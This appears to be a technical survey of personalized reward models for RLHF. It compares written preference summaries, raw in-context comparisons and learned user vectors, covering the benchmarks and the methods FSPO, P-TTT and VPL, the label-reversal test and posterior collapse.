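# Written summaries, raw examples and learned vectors as ways to give a reward model a user's past choices

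## The prediction task, the three forms and the test data

A personalized reward model predicts which of two responses a particular person will prefer, based on that person's earlier choices. It is a variant of the reward model, a standard tool for training chatbots. To build an ordinary reward model, a developer shows people two responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and uses thousands of these judgments to train a model to score any response. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

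An ordinary reward model scores a response the same way for every user. A personalized one also takes in information about the user, so the same response can score well for one person and badly for another. People rarely provide a description of their tastes, so most systems infer them from past choices. The model can receive those choices as a short written summary, as raw examples copied into its prompt, or as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the user.

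### Scores and choices

The unit of evidence is the comparison: a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one the user preferred. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). It is usually a language model whose last layer puts out one score instead of the next word. To connect scores with choices, nearly all systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

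P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 0.69 chance of winning. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The training penalty for each recorded choice is −log P. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

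The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice just as well as scores of 50 and 0. A raw score therefore has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, concludes that researchers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons outside the training data, its calibration and its downstream effects.

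The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the user chose. Guessing gives 50%. Some researchers pool all test comparisons, while others compute an accuracy for each user and average those, so that users with more comparisons don't count for more. *PerSPL* (2026), a study of learning from few labeled comparisons, includes both kinds of accuracy in one table.

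A score shared by all users cannot match everyone's choices when users disagree. Suppose half of all users prefer A and half prefer B. Whichever response scores higher, the model is right about one half and wrong about the other. If d is the score difference, the average training penalty is −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d), which is smallest at d = 0, where the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. More data of the same kind would not change that. With a 70–30 split, the best difference is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The model then predicts 70% of users' choices correctly and is wrong about everyone in the minority.

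Poddar and colleagues tested reward models that had no information about the user. They used simulated users of two types and removed the pairs on which both types agreed. A reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 reached 49.84% accuracy, and one built on the much larger Llama-2-7B reached 47.17%. This kind of model, trained on everyone's comparisons, is the unpersonalized baseline that a personalized model has to outperform.

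The remedy is to add a variable z for the user:

P(user z prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

The variable z has to change how the responses score relative to each other. If it only added 2 points to every score for a certain user, the points would cancel in the subtraction and every prediction would stay the same.

Usually, z comes from the context set, the past comparisons from which the model may learn about the user, which are kept separate from the test comparisons. In principle z could be a user ID instead, but Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons against this in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most datasets lack IDs, partly for privacy, and a model that relies only on IDs has no information about a new user.

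### One user in three forms

Take an invented user, Ines, with a context set of three comparisons.

| Prompt | Response Ines chose | Response Ines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get coffee out of a cotton shirt? | Rinse it cold from the back, rub in dish soap, wait ten minutes, then wash. | Coffee contains tannins, which cling to cotton. There are several approaches, each with its own merits… |
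| Can I reheat rice? | Yes, if it went into the fridge within an hour. Heat it until it steams, and only once. | Great question! Many people wonder about this. Cooked rice can carry bacterial spores… |
| Why did the Hanseatic League decline? | A page on stronger territorial states, Dutch competition and shifting trade routes, with a paragraph on how each one hurt the League. | Stronger states and new trade routes. |

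As raw in-context examples, the contents of this table go into the reward model's prompt almost unchanged. Nam and colleagues introduce each piece with a plain label, such as "I chose this response", and then add the new conversation. A written summary of the same evidence, in 30 words, could be:

> The user prefers short, direct instructions for household questions, with no small talk or background. For history questions, they prefer a longer answer that gives several causes and explains how each one worked.

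A user vector could be (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6), though the vectors in Nam and colleagues' experiments had 512 numbers.

Copying the comparisons keeps every detail, including the fact that Ines chose the longer response only in the Hanseatic comparison, but it makes the prompt long. If each response ran to 300 words, three comparisons would add 1,800 words, not counting the questions. The reward model also has to infer which differences mattered. In the rice comparison, the response Ines chose is shorter, skips the greeting and commits to a yes, and any of these could be her reason. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. A single choice is uncertain evidence of taste, and it often doesn't show whether content or presentation decided it. Users in their setting commonly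 have 5 to 15 comparisons, which leaves many of these ambiguities unresolved.

A summary settles them in advance. It is short, Ines can read and correct it, and another language model can use it directly. But this summary turns a single choice about medieval trade into a rule about history questions, and a reader can't tell that the rule rests on one choice. A poor summarizer might write "asks about laundry, food and history", which is true of Ines but useless for predicting her choices. To avoid this on their chat datasets, Nam and colleagues tell the summarizer to ignore the topics of particular conversations. They limit summaries to 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset.

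The vector stays the same size however many comparisons Ines adds. It takes little storage, lets a system measure how similar two users are, and may capture subtle tastes that are hard to put into words. But people can't read it, and only the reward model from the same training can use it. Researchers disagree about whether the compression reduces accuracy. Poddar and colleagues report that they could compress preference information into a vector without hurting the reward model. Nam and colleagues suspect that a fixed-length vector reduces performance, and offer this as the reason the vector method did little better than the baseline in their own harder tests.

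### Simulated users

To test these three forms, researchers need data from people whose tastes differ, with several recorded choices from each person. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues found no large, realistic dataset of this kind, so they made two artificial ones that later papers have kept using.

Pets is the simpler dataset. Every comparison has the same prompt, a request to talk about one kind of pet, and each response describes a dog, a cat, a bird or a rabbit (Kim and Kim, 2026, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Both types of user like birds best and rabbits least. One type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs, so they disagree on one of the six possible pairings of animals. Poddar and colleagues' unpersonalized GPT-2 baseline scored 94.92% on the full set and 63.27% on the pairs where the two types disagree.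 The second score is above 50% because one group was larger and the baseline predicted that group's preference. Pairs on which everyone agrees can therefore make an unpersonalized model look excellent. Nam and colleagues use a version split evenly between dog and cat lovers, plus a harder test in which the model is trained on those users and then tested on people who care about birds and rabbits.

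Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They used the scores to simulate types of user. In UltraFeedback-P-2, one type always picks the more helpful response and the other always picks the more honest one. If response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and response B scores 3 and 5, the first type picks A and the second picks B. UltraFeedback-P-4 has one type for each of the four attributes. They dropped pairs on which all types agreed or had no preference. P-4 keeps a pair if even one type disagrees with the rest, so two given users still agree on part of the data. Later papers use their own versions, which differ. The P-2 version in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 7,516 training samples and 832 test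 samples, each with four context comparisons from a common pool of 100. The unpersonalized baseline scored 49.88% on it, again about chance.

A P-2 user's taste consists of one yes-or-no fact. With strict filtering, a model that could tell the honest response from the helpful one would be able to infer that fact from a single context comparison. The hard part is judging from the text which response is honest and which is helpful.

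PersonalLLM has far more varied users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from strong models of the time, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They then took ten existing reward models and defined each simulated user as a mixture of them:

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y).

The weights w are random, and one setting controls how unequal they are. At one extreme, each user's preferences match a single reward model, and at the other, all users have the same preferences. At settings in between, a majority of the simulated users preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues prompted a reward model to judge on behalf of described personas, a majority agreed on close to 90% of the prompts. They do not present the simulated users as faithful copies of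 people, and they list the realism of the personas among the benchmark's limits.

The way researchers simulate users can favor one form over another. Each UltraFeedback-P user type has an English name, so a perfect summary is one sentence long ("prefers honest answers"). A PersonalLLM user is a weighted sum of shared reward functions, which is the structure a low-rank reward model assumes. Ten weights describe such a user completely, but there may be no good sentence to describe a user who is mostly the third reward model with some of the seventh.

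### Real people

PRISM is the main dataset of real people with individual records. It covers about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Each held up to six conversations, some on a free topic and others on values or controversial subjects. Before starting, participants also rated how much they cared about eight qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on preferences that change over time, describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines such a survey with each user's numerical ratings of several responses to the same prompt. Researchers have to turn the ratings into comparisons themselves. Ryan and colleagues pair up all the responses at each turn and discard pairs whose ratings are too close.

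Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. *PEARL* reports about 200,000 voters but notes that the votes have no persistent user IDs. Ryan and colleagues used a release of 33,000 conversations that can be grouped by user, and found 13,383 users, who averaged about two and a half conversations each. They kept only users with at least five comparisons and questions on which tastes could plausibly differ, which left 131 users. These and 723 PRISM users make up their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench.

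Real choices are messier than simulated ones, which affects all three forms. An UltraFeedback-P user applies one rule to every pair, whereas Ines wants short answers about cooking and detailed ones about history. Simulated users of different types also judge the same pairs, so their disagreements are directly visible. In PRISM, people bring their own questions, so two participants have few pairs in common, and a model can easily treat a difference in subject as a difference in taste. Poddar and colleagues tried to imitate human inconsistency by flipping context labels at random, and their vector model still beat the baseline with a quarter of the labels flipped. This is a mild test, because random errors tend to average out over more comparisons, while tastes that depend on the situation do not.

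### Oracles and new users

Researchers estimate how high a personalized model could score by testing an oracle, a reward model that receives the user's true or self-stated preferences. For UltraFeedback-P, Nam and colleagues name the user's attributes in the prompt. With a reward model of half a billion parameters, the oracle scored 69.1% on P-2 and 70.6% on P-4, while the baseline scored 58.1% and 53.5%. The oracle still gets almost a third of the pairs wrong, because the prompt tells the model, for example, that a user values honesty, but not which response GPT-4 rated as more honest.

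On PRISM, the same baseline scored 59.8% and an oracle given the participants' survey ratings scored 62.6%. The small gap may mean that real people differ less in their choices than simulated types do, or that eight ratings of importance are a poor guide to what someone will pick. Nam and colleagues' summary-based model scored 62.9%, slightly above this oracle, which gives some support to the second explanation. An oracle's score on real data is therefore an estimate rather than a strict upper limit. Synthetic data allow a firmer limit. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses synthetic users whose reward functions are known exactly because the experimenters set them. It also scores users with other people's vectors, and counts as personalization only what a user's own vector adds beyond that.

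Results also depend on whether the test users appeared in the training data. In a test on held-out conversations, the model has trained on some of a person's chats and predicts their choices in another. In Nam and colleagues' PRISM experiment, it learns from five conversations and predicts the sixth. In a test on held-out users, the model has no training data from the person and must rely on their context set. This is closer to a chatbot's situation when someone signs up, and gains from personalization are harder to achieve on real data. On held-out conversations, the raw-example, vector and summary models scored between 60.1% and 62.9%, all above the baseline's 59.8%. On 308 new users, they scored between 59.1% and 60.6%, while the baseline reached 62.9% by following the majority. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small relative to the variety of tastes in it.

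Simulated data can blur this distinction. A "new" user in UltraFeedback-P belongs to a type that was already in the training data. PersonalLLM allows a real test on new users, since each new set of weights defines a new user. Wang and colleagues draw half of their PersonalLLM test samples from 20 unseen users, but they report a single accuracy for known and unseen users together.

When there are few real users, chance also has a large effect on the scores. *PerSPL* found 38 people in the Chatbot Arena data with at least 25 training comparisons, and in each of five runs randomly assigned half of them to the known group and half to the new one. A ready-made reward model with no information about any of these users averaged 80.3% on the known users and 76.9% on the new ones.

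## Raw comparisons in the prompt, and the label reversal test

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A personalized reward model that used it would read three of Ines's choices and score new responses according to her taste.

Without special training, models do this poorly. In *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, off-the-shelf language models struggled to infer preferences from feedback in the prompt, and fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did better. Developers therefore often train the reward model with comparisons already in its prompt. One training step works like this:

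1. Choose a user, draw a few of their comparisons as the context set, and set aside another comparison as the target.
2. Write the context comparisons into the prompt, labeling each response as chosen or rejected. Add the target's prompt and one of its two responses, and let the model score that response. Do the same with the other response.
3. Compute the Bradley-Terry penalty for the target comparison, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

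After training on many users, the weights stay fixed. A new user needs no further training, because only the text in the prompt changes.

### Choosing which comparisons to include

Someone with hundreds of past comparisons has too many for one prompt, so the system has to select some. A common method is retrieval, in which an embedding model turns each prompt into a vector and the system picks the past comparisons whose prompt vectors are closest to the new prompt's. If Ines asks how to freeze soup, her rice comparison is probably more useful than the one about the Hanseatic League.

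Zollo and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 1,000 simulated PersonalLLM users. For each user's new prompt, they retrieved five similar prompts and took the user's most and least preferred of the eight responses available for each. They put one, three or five of these examples into the prompt of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model then wrote a response and the simulated user's reward function scored it, so the experiment tested writing rather than judging.

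Showing only the winning responses worked best, better than showing winners and losers together. The model could imitate a good response but made poor use of the contrast between good and bad responses, and a reward model needs that contrast. Losing responses falsely labeled as winning still worked better than no examples, probably because all eight responses came from stronger models than Llama-3-8B. Correctly labeled losing responses helped more, so the labels had some effect.

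Retrieval can also draw on other people's choices, which helps when a new user has no past comparison on a prompt like the current one. Zollo and colleagues gave each test user five comparisons on random topics and built a database of 10,000 earlier users with 50 comparisons each. They represented each user by the average difference between the embeddings of winning and losing responses. For each test user, they found the 20 most similar earlier users and took the three examples from those users' histories that were closest to the new prompt. These examples worked slightly better than the test user's own unrelated ones.

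### Training a model to learn a new person's reward

*Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a single transformer with a loss that depends on the user's history, so that it can adapt to each user's feedback. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), short for few-shot preference optimization, applies a similar idea to full chat responses. It treats each user as a small learning task and trains the model to solve new ones from a few examples, an approach known as meta-learning.

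FSPO trains the chatbot itself and derives a reward from the probability the chatbot gives to a response:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here x includes the user's comparisons as well as the new question, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The training loss pushes the difference in log-ratios between the chosen and the rejected response toward a fixed value, 1/(2β). Singh and colleagues describe a context of N choices as an N-bit description of the user, since each choice is one bit, so four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and eight at most 256.

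Because real data are scarce, Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic comparisons. They wanted the data to be varied, but consistent enough to rule out shortcuts, which are patterns that lower the training penalty but don't carry over to new users. A short persona often leaves a choice open. If it doesn't mention diet, the same user can be labeled as preferring a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a line to the persona that would justify the same pick later. This reduced the entropy of the labels from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip, to 0.13. They also had the labeling model judge each pair in both orders, and dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict.

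They trained Llama 3.2 3B on these data and tested it on simulated users it had not seen. A GPT-4o judge, given each user's description, preferred FSPO's responses to unpersonalized ones 65.7% of the time with one example in the prompt, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. Putting examples in the prompt without this training gave 63.2%. In another version, the model first writes a description of the user from the examples, then answers using both. This combination of raw examples and a written summary reached 90.3%, almost the same as an oracle given the true description (90.9%).

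Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real people, who made nine choices and then compared responses to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's responses over the base model's 68% of the time, and over those of a model fine-tuned on the same data without personalization 72% of the time.

FSPO reached 82.8% accuracy as a reward model on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for an unpersonalized model with the same loss. FSPO's accuracy is about 20 points above the best result Nam and colleagues obtained on PRISM. The two sets of results are hard to compare, because Singh and colleagues describe their experiment in one short paragraph without explaining how they turned the ratings into comparisons.

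FSPO's simulated test users came from the same process as its training users. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ask what happens with a person unlike anyone in the training data. They describe each response by a list of known features and each person by a list of weights θ, so that the person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. For context comparison i, let d_i be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Their simplified transformer, a single layer of linear attention, predicts a new choice from

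s = (1/N) Σ d_i^T U d_new,

where d_new is the feature difference between the two new responses and U is a matrix learned from many people. The model averages the chosen-minus-rejected differences and measures how well the new difference lines up with that average.

Sun and colleagues prove that for some people this model's predicted probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited examples, because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Once someone picks the shorter response nearly every time, caring twice as much about length barely changes their choices. Recovering θ from the average therefore takes a nonlinear function, but U can apply only a linear one, fitted to the people in the training data.

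The proof is about this one-layer linear model, so it does not show that the yes-or-no labels are at fault, as the paper claims. Ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from enough yes-or-no choices, provided the features vary in every direction. The labels therefore contain the information, and the linear model fails to extract all of it. Even when the model's probability is wrong, it can still rank the right response first.

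In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy dropped sharply for people unlike those in training, including with GPT-2, a full transformer. On synthetic data, GPT-2 predicted 92.5% of choices for new people similar to those in training and 69.4% for people drawn from a different distribution. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. In a standard model of decision-making, strong preferences produce fast choices, and the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the difference in reward. With response times, GPT-2 predicted 90.5% and 87.5% of choices for the two groups, respectively. On 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect. With chat responses, reading time would also distort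 the measurement, since a person who takes longer may have had more to read.

### Reversing the labels

These results show that examples in a prompt can help, but they don't show whether the model uses the examples' labels. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the context comparisons and leaving the text unchanged. If someone's history shows a preference for honesty over helpfulness, the reversed history describes someone with the opposite preference, so a model that relies on the labels should change its prediction.

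Reversing a few labels doesn't always imply the opposite target preference. With four types of user, an altered history may fit none of them, or may fit two that disagree about the target. Wang and colleagues therefore checked each reversal against the rules that define the simulated users. A reversal passed only if the original history determined the target preference, the altered history fitted at least one type, and every type it fitted preferred the other target response.

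They then measured the flip rate on the targets that the model had predicted correctly. The flip rate is the share of valid reversals after which the model picked the other response. Each target counted equally, however many valid reversals it had. A model that followed the labels perfectly would score 100%, and one that ignored them would score 0%.

Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B were trained as reward models with four comparisons in the prompt. Reversing the labels on those comparisons changed the model's prediction in 14.05% of cases (the flip rate), averaged across both models and three datasets, UltraFeedback-P-2, UltraFeedback-P-4 and PersonalLLM. In the other 85.95% of cases, the model made the same prediction for a user with the opposite history.

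Training accuracy shows that the models used the examples. On UltraFeedback-P-2, Qwen fitted 48.44% of its training comparisons without examples and 97.06% with them, while Llama went from 49.55% to 99.81%. On test comparisons, however, Qwen with examples scored only 53.33% and Llama 51.88%, a few points above the unpersonalized baseline.

The models used something in the examples to fit the training data without learning what users like. Wang and colleagues suspect shortcuts such as recognizing earlier questions. Each training case draws its four context comparisons from the pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million different sets. With only 7,516 training cases, the four questions identify a case almost uniquely. A model could therefore memorize that response A wins when a given target appears with those four questions, without using the labels. This wouldn't help on the test set, which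 has new target prompts. This explanation fits the numbers, but the reversal test doesn't show which cue the models used.

Telling the model to read the labels did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt, in both training and testing, that explained the labels and told Qwen to reward responses in line with the chosen examples. This helped a little on UltraFeedback-P-2, where the flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% and accuracy on test comparisons rose about half a point, to 53.97%. On UltraFeedback-P-4, the flip rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17% and accuracy fell from 60.46% to 58.80%.

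### Larger models and other training data

Wang and colleagues tested models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than the chatbots people use in 2026. Their result also depends on the training data. Singh and colleagues train on many more users, and they draw a new context set each time a user comes up in training, so the model can't tie a target to one fixed set of questions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way might well score higher on the reversal test.

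There is some evidence that larger models use feedback in the prompt. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they improved in a setup where the history determined which of two responses was preferred, which is close to what the reversal test measures. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that, in text generation with models of at least 3 billion parameters, plain examples in the prompt beat every method that used a reward model to steer the writing. At 7 billion parameters the lead was about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote. But a model can do well on ROUGE-1 by imitating good examples, as in Zollo and colleagues' experiment, without learning anything from the rejected ones.

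Examples can also include the user's reasons for each choice. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators and prompted an LLM judge with a single annotator's labels and reasoning. If Ines had written "too much chemistry" next to the rejected coffee response, the model would not have to infer why she rejected it.

### Writing the comparisons into the weights

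Wang and colleagues propose Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT) as a remedy. Test-time training updates a small set of a model's weights while the model is in use. P-TTT makes one update for each context comparison, using a formula in which the label sets the direction of the update.

The weights in question belong to the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. This part first computes a long list of activations k from its input and then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce its output. P-TTT gives each user a personal version of W in every sixth layer and leaves the rest of the model as it is. For each context comparison, it takes these steps:

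1. Run the prompt and the chosen response through the model and record k at the last token, where the model has processed the whole response. Call this k_chosen.
2. Do the same for the rejected response to get k_rejected. A mask stops the model from looking at one response while it processes the other.
3. Take v, a direction associated with high reward. It comes from the weights of the model's final scoring layer, passed through a learned linear map.
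4. Update W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)^T, where η is a step size of 0.5.

The formula is one step of gradient descent on the loss −v^T W (k_chosen − k_rejected), which is low when the chosen response produces more output along v than the rejected one. The loss is linear in W, so its gradient has a simple formula that requires no backpropagation through the model at this stage. The gradient also doesn't depend on earlier updates, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter.

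To score a new response, the system removes the old comparisons from the prompt, runs the response through the model, and applies the personal W only at the last token. During the original training, Wang and colleagues apply these updates and then adjust all of the model's shared weights to predict the target comparison, so the model learns to produce activations that make the updates useful.

The label reversal test has a simple answer in this system. Write d_i for k_chosen − k_rejected in context comparison i. After all updates, W has changed by η v Σ d_i^T. Now take two new responses, A and B, with activations k_A and k_B. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes a single transformer block whose output goes straight to the scoring vector v_r. The lead of A over B then changes by

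ΔM = v_r^T (η v Σ d_i^T)(k_A − k_B) = η (v_r · v) Σ d_i · (k_A − k_B).

Reversing every label turns each d_i into −d_i and leaves everything else alone, so ΔM becomes −ΔM.

Suppose the activations had only two entries, one for brevity and one for background detail. In Ines's coffee comparison, let the chosen response have k = (1, 0) and the rejected one k = (0, 1), so d = (1, −1). A new pair has k_A = (0.9, 0.2) and k_B = (0.3, 0.7), so k_A − k_B = (0.6, −0.5). With η = 0.5 and v_r · v = 1, the update raises A's lead by 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55, or lowers it by the same amount if the label is reversed.

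Even so, the prediction may stay the same when the label is reversed. If A led by 0.2 before the update, its lead becomes 0.75 with the true label and −0.35 with the reversed one, so the prediction flips. If A led by 0.8, its lead becomes 1.35 or 0.25, and A wins both times. The real model also has several altered layers. A change in one alters the input to the next, which responds nonlinearly, so the symmetry is no longer exact. Some of the test's reversals also swap only part of the labels. P-TTT's flip rate in the test was 77.81%.

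Accuracy rose as well. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in percent.

| Method | UltraFeedback-P-2 | UltraFeedback-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 |
| Raw in-context examples | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 |
| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 |
| P-TTT with the comparisons also left in the prompt | 75.84 | 64.06 | 61.10 |
| P-TTT with updates at every token | 59.50 | 50.24 | 53.65 |
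| P-TTT with a next-token objective | 50.12 | 58.19 | 49.95 |

With Llama-3.2-1B, P-TTT beat raw examples by 74.48% to 51.88% on UltraFeedback-P-2, and by 64.60% to 60.08% and 62.50% to 56.02% on the other two datasets. The gain is largest on UltraFeedback-P-2, where the two types of user have exactly opposite preferences and only the labels distinguish them.

The last two rows of the table are ablations, versions with one part changed. In one, the model updates W at every token of the context responses and applies it at every token of the new response, though a preference concerns a whole response and most single tokens carry little information about it. This version did worse than the baseline on UltraFeedback-P-4. The other keeps the updates at the last token but replaces the preference loss with one designed for predicting text, and it is about as accurate as the baseline. Changing weights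 at test time is not enough to produce the gain, because the update also has to encode which response won.

P-TTT starts from raw comparisons, with no summary or separate encoder, which is a reason to group it with the raw-example methods. But once it has made the updates, the system can discard the text, and leaving the comparisons in the prompt hardly changes accuracy. The stored updates are also much smaller than a set of personal weight matrices. Every update to a layer uses the same v, so users differ only in the sum of the d_i, and P-TTT in effect stores one fixed-length vector per altered layer. Zollo and colleagues' user embeddings and the average in Sun and colleagues' linear model are also built from chosen-minus-rejected differences.

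On this view P-TTT is closer to a user-vector method, and Ines could not read or correct the stored sum. Her preferences for a short answer about rice and a long one about the Hanseatic League would partly cancel out in that sum, unless the activations represent length and subject together. But P-TTT computes its vector by a fixed rule in which the label sets the sign, while an encoder has to learn from data what the labels mean.

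## A vector inferred by an encoder: variational preference learning

An encoder is a neural network that takes a person's comparisons and outputs a user vector. Poddar and colleagues introduced one in 2024 with variational preference learning (VPL). Researchers still compare new methods with VPL, as *PerSPL* did in October 2026.

### From comparisons to a score

VPL has an encoder, which infers the user vector z, and a decoder, which uses z to score responses. With Ines's three comparisons, it works like this:

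1. A pretrained language model reads each question together with one of its responses and turns the text into an embedding. Three comparisons give six embeddings. This model's weights stay frozen, so the system can compute the embeddings once and store them.
2. A small network combines the chosen and the rejected embedding of each comparison into one vector.
3. An attention layer merges the three resulting vectors and puts out a mean μ and a variance σ² for every entry of z.
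4. The system draws z at random from the normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and variance.
5. The decoder takes the embedding of a new response, with z attached, and returns the score r(x, y, z).

In Poddar and colleagues' experiments, z had 512 entries with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama-2-7B. Ryan and colleagues, who adapted the code for their own benchmark, drew z at random during training but set the variance to zero during testing, so that the same comparisons always gave the same scores.

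The variance measures uncertainty about the user. If Ines had made only one choice, and everyone else would have made the same one, it would reveal nothing about her, so the variance should stay large. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to pick the questions that would reveal most about z. The system then did as well with half as many answers.

### The training objective

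Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to maximize

E[log P(A preferred to B | z)] − β · KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

Here A is the response the user chose in a target comparison, q is the encoder's distribution over z, and E is the average over draws from q. The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty with its sign reversed, so it is high when the scores predict the user's choices well.

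The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p(z). The prior describes a user about whom the model has no information, usually with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. The number β sets how much this distance costs. With such a prior, the cost of one entry before multiplying by β is

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

At μ = 0 and σ² = 1, the penalty is zero. If the encoder infers μ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.25 from Ines's choices, the penalty is 0.72. Moving away from the prior therefore reduces the total loss only if it improves the predictions. This discourages the encoder from memorizing individual histories and keeps new users' vectors in the region the decoder was trained on.

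Ideally, training would maximize the probability of a user's choices averaged over every possible z, but that average is too hard to compute. Training instead maximizes an objective that, with β = 1, is a lower bound on the logarithm of that average. The method is named after variational inference, the technique of working with such a bound.

Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for Pets and to 0 for UltraFeedback-P, so their UltraFeedback-P results come from a version with no pull toward the prior. They also paired each target comparison with four or eight different draws of context comparisons, which proved essential on larger datasets. This pairing also guards against the memorization that Wang and colleagues later suspected in raw-example models.

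### The results in 2024

VPL with GPT-2 reached 100% accuracy on the Pets pairs that divide dog and cat lovers. On UltraFeedback-P-2, where the unpersonalized baseline was at chance, it reached 74.75%, and on UltraFeedback-P-4 it raised accuracy from 53.48% to 61.49%. With Llama-2-7B, which Poddar and colleagues trained only once, VPL reached 76.41% on P-2. They also tested a model that predicts a range of scores for each response to reflect disagreement among users, but has no information about the individual user. It did no better than the baseline on either UltraFeedback dataset.

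When Poddar and colleagues flipped half of the context labels at random, which removes all information about the user, VPL's accuracy fell to the baseline's. So this model did use the labels, unlike most of the raw-example models in Wang and colleagues' reversal test. In a second test, every user in the P-4 data valued honesty. VPL scored 77.16% and the baseline 77.04%, so the encoder did not reduce accuracy where there was nothing to personalize. These scores also give a rough estimate of how well a model can do when the user's type is known, and the 61.49% on the mixed P-4 data was well below this.

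The test was favorable in one respect, because all simulated users answered questions from the same small pool (100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2-7B). Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey that a new user fills in and leave preferences that come up in ordinary conversation to future work.

Embedded examples can also go straight to a scoring network, without first being combined into one user vector. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trained a small transformer, separate from the language model, to do this. Each input combines the embedding of a question and answer with the score that a group of people gave the answer. New answers go in with a zero in place of the score, and the transformer predicts the missing scores. It has no position encodings, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions. It trains on many groups, with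 a random number of examples each time, so it can adapt to new groups without any change to its weights. The data were survey answers, not chat responses. With 15 or 20 examples, its predictions for new groups beat the next best method by 7.1% on average for US demographic groups and 8.4% for countries. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later tested it on pairwise comparisons. It adapted well to new PersonalLLM users but failed to learn the preferences in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose users disagree about nearly every pair.

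### Posterior collapse

VPL training can fail through posterior collapse (the "posterior" is the distribution q), where z stops carrying information about the user and the decoder stops using it. The result is an unpersonalized reward model. This failure was already known from variational autoencoders, the family of models on which VPL is based. Kim and Kim reported it for preference learning in March 2026.

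They suggest two causes. The first is that choices are noisy and ambiguous and long texts are hard to compress into a vector, so z is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. After that, a better z no longer improves the predictions, so the encoder gets little training signal. The second is that the decoder receives the whole prompt and response, so it can learn what people like on average and predict many choices without z.

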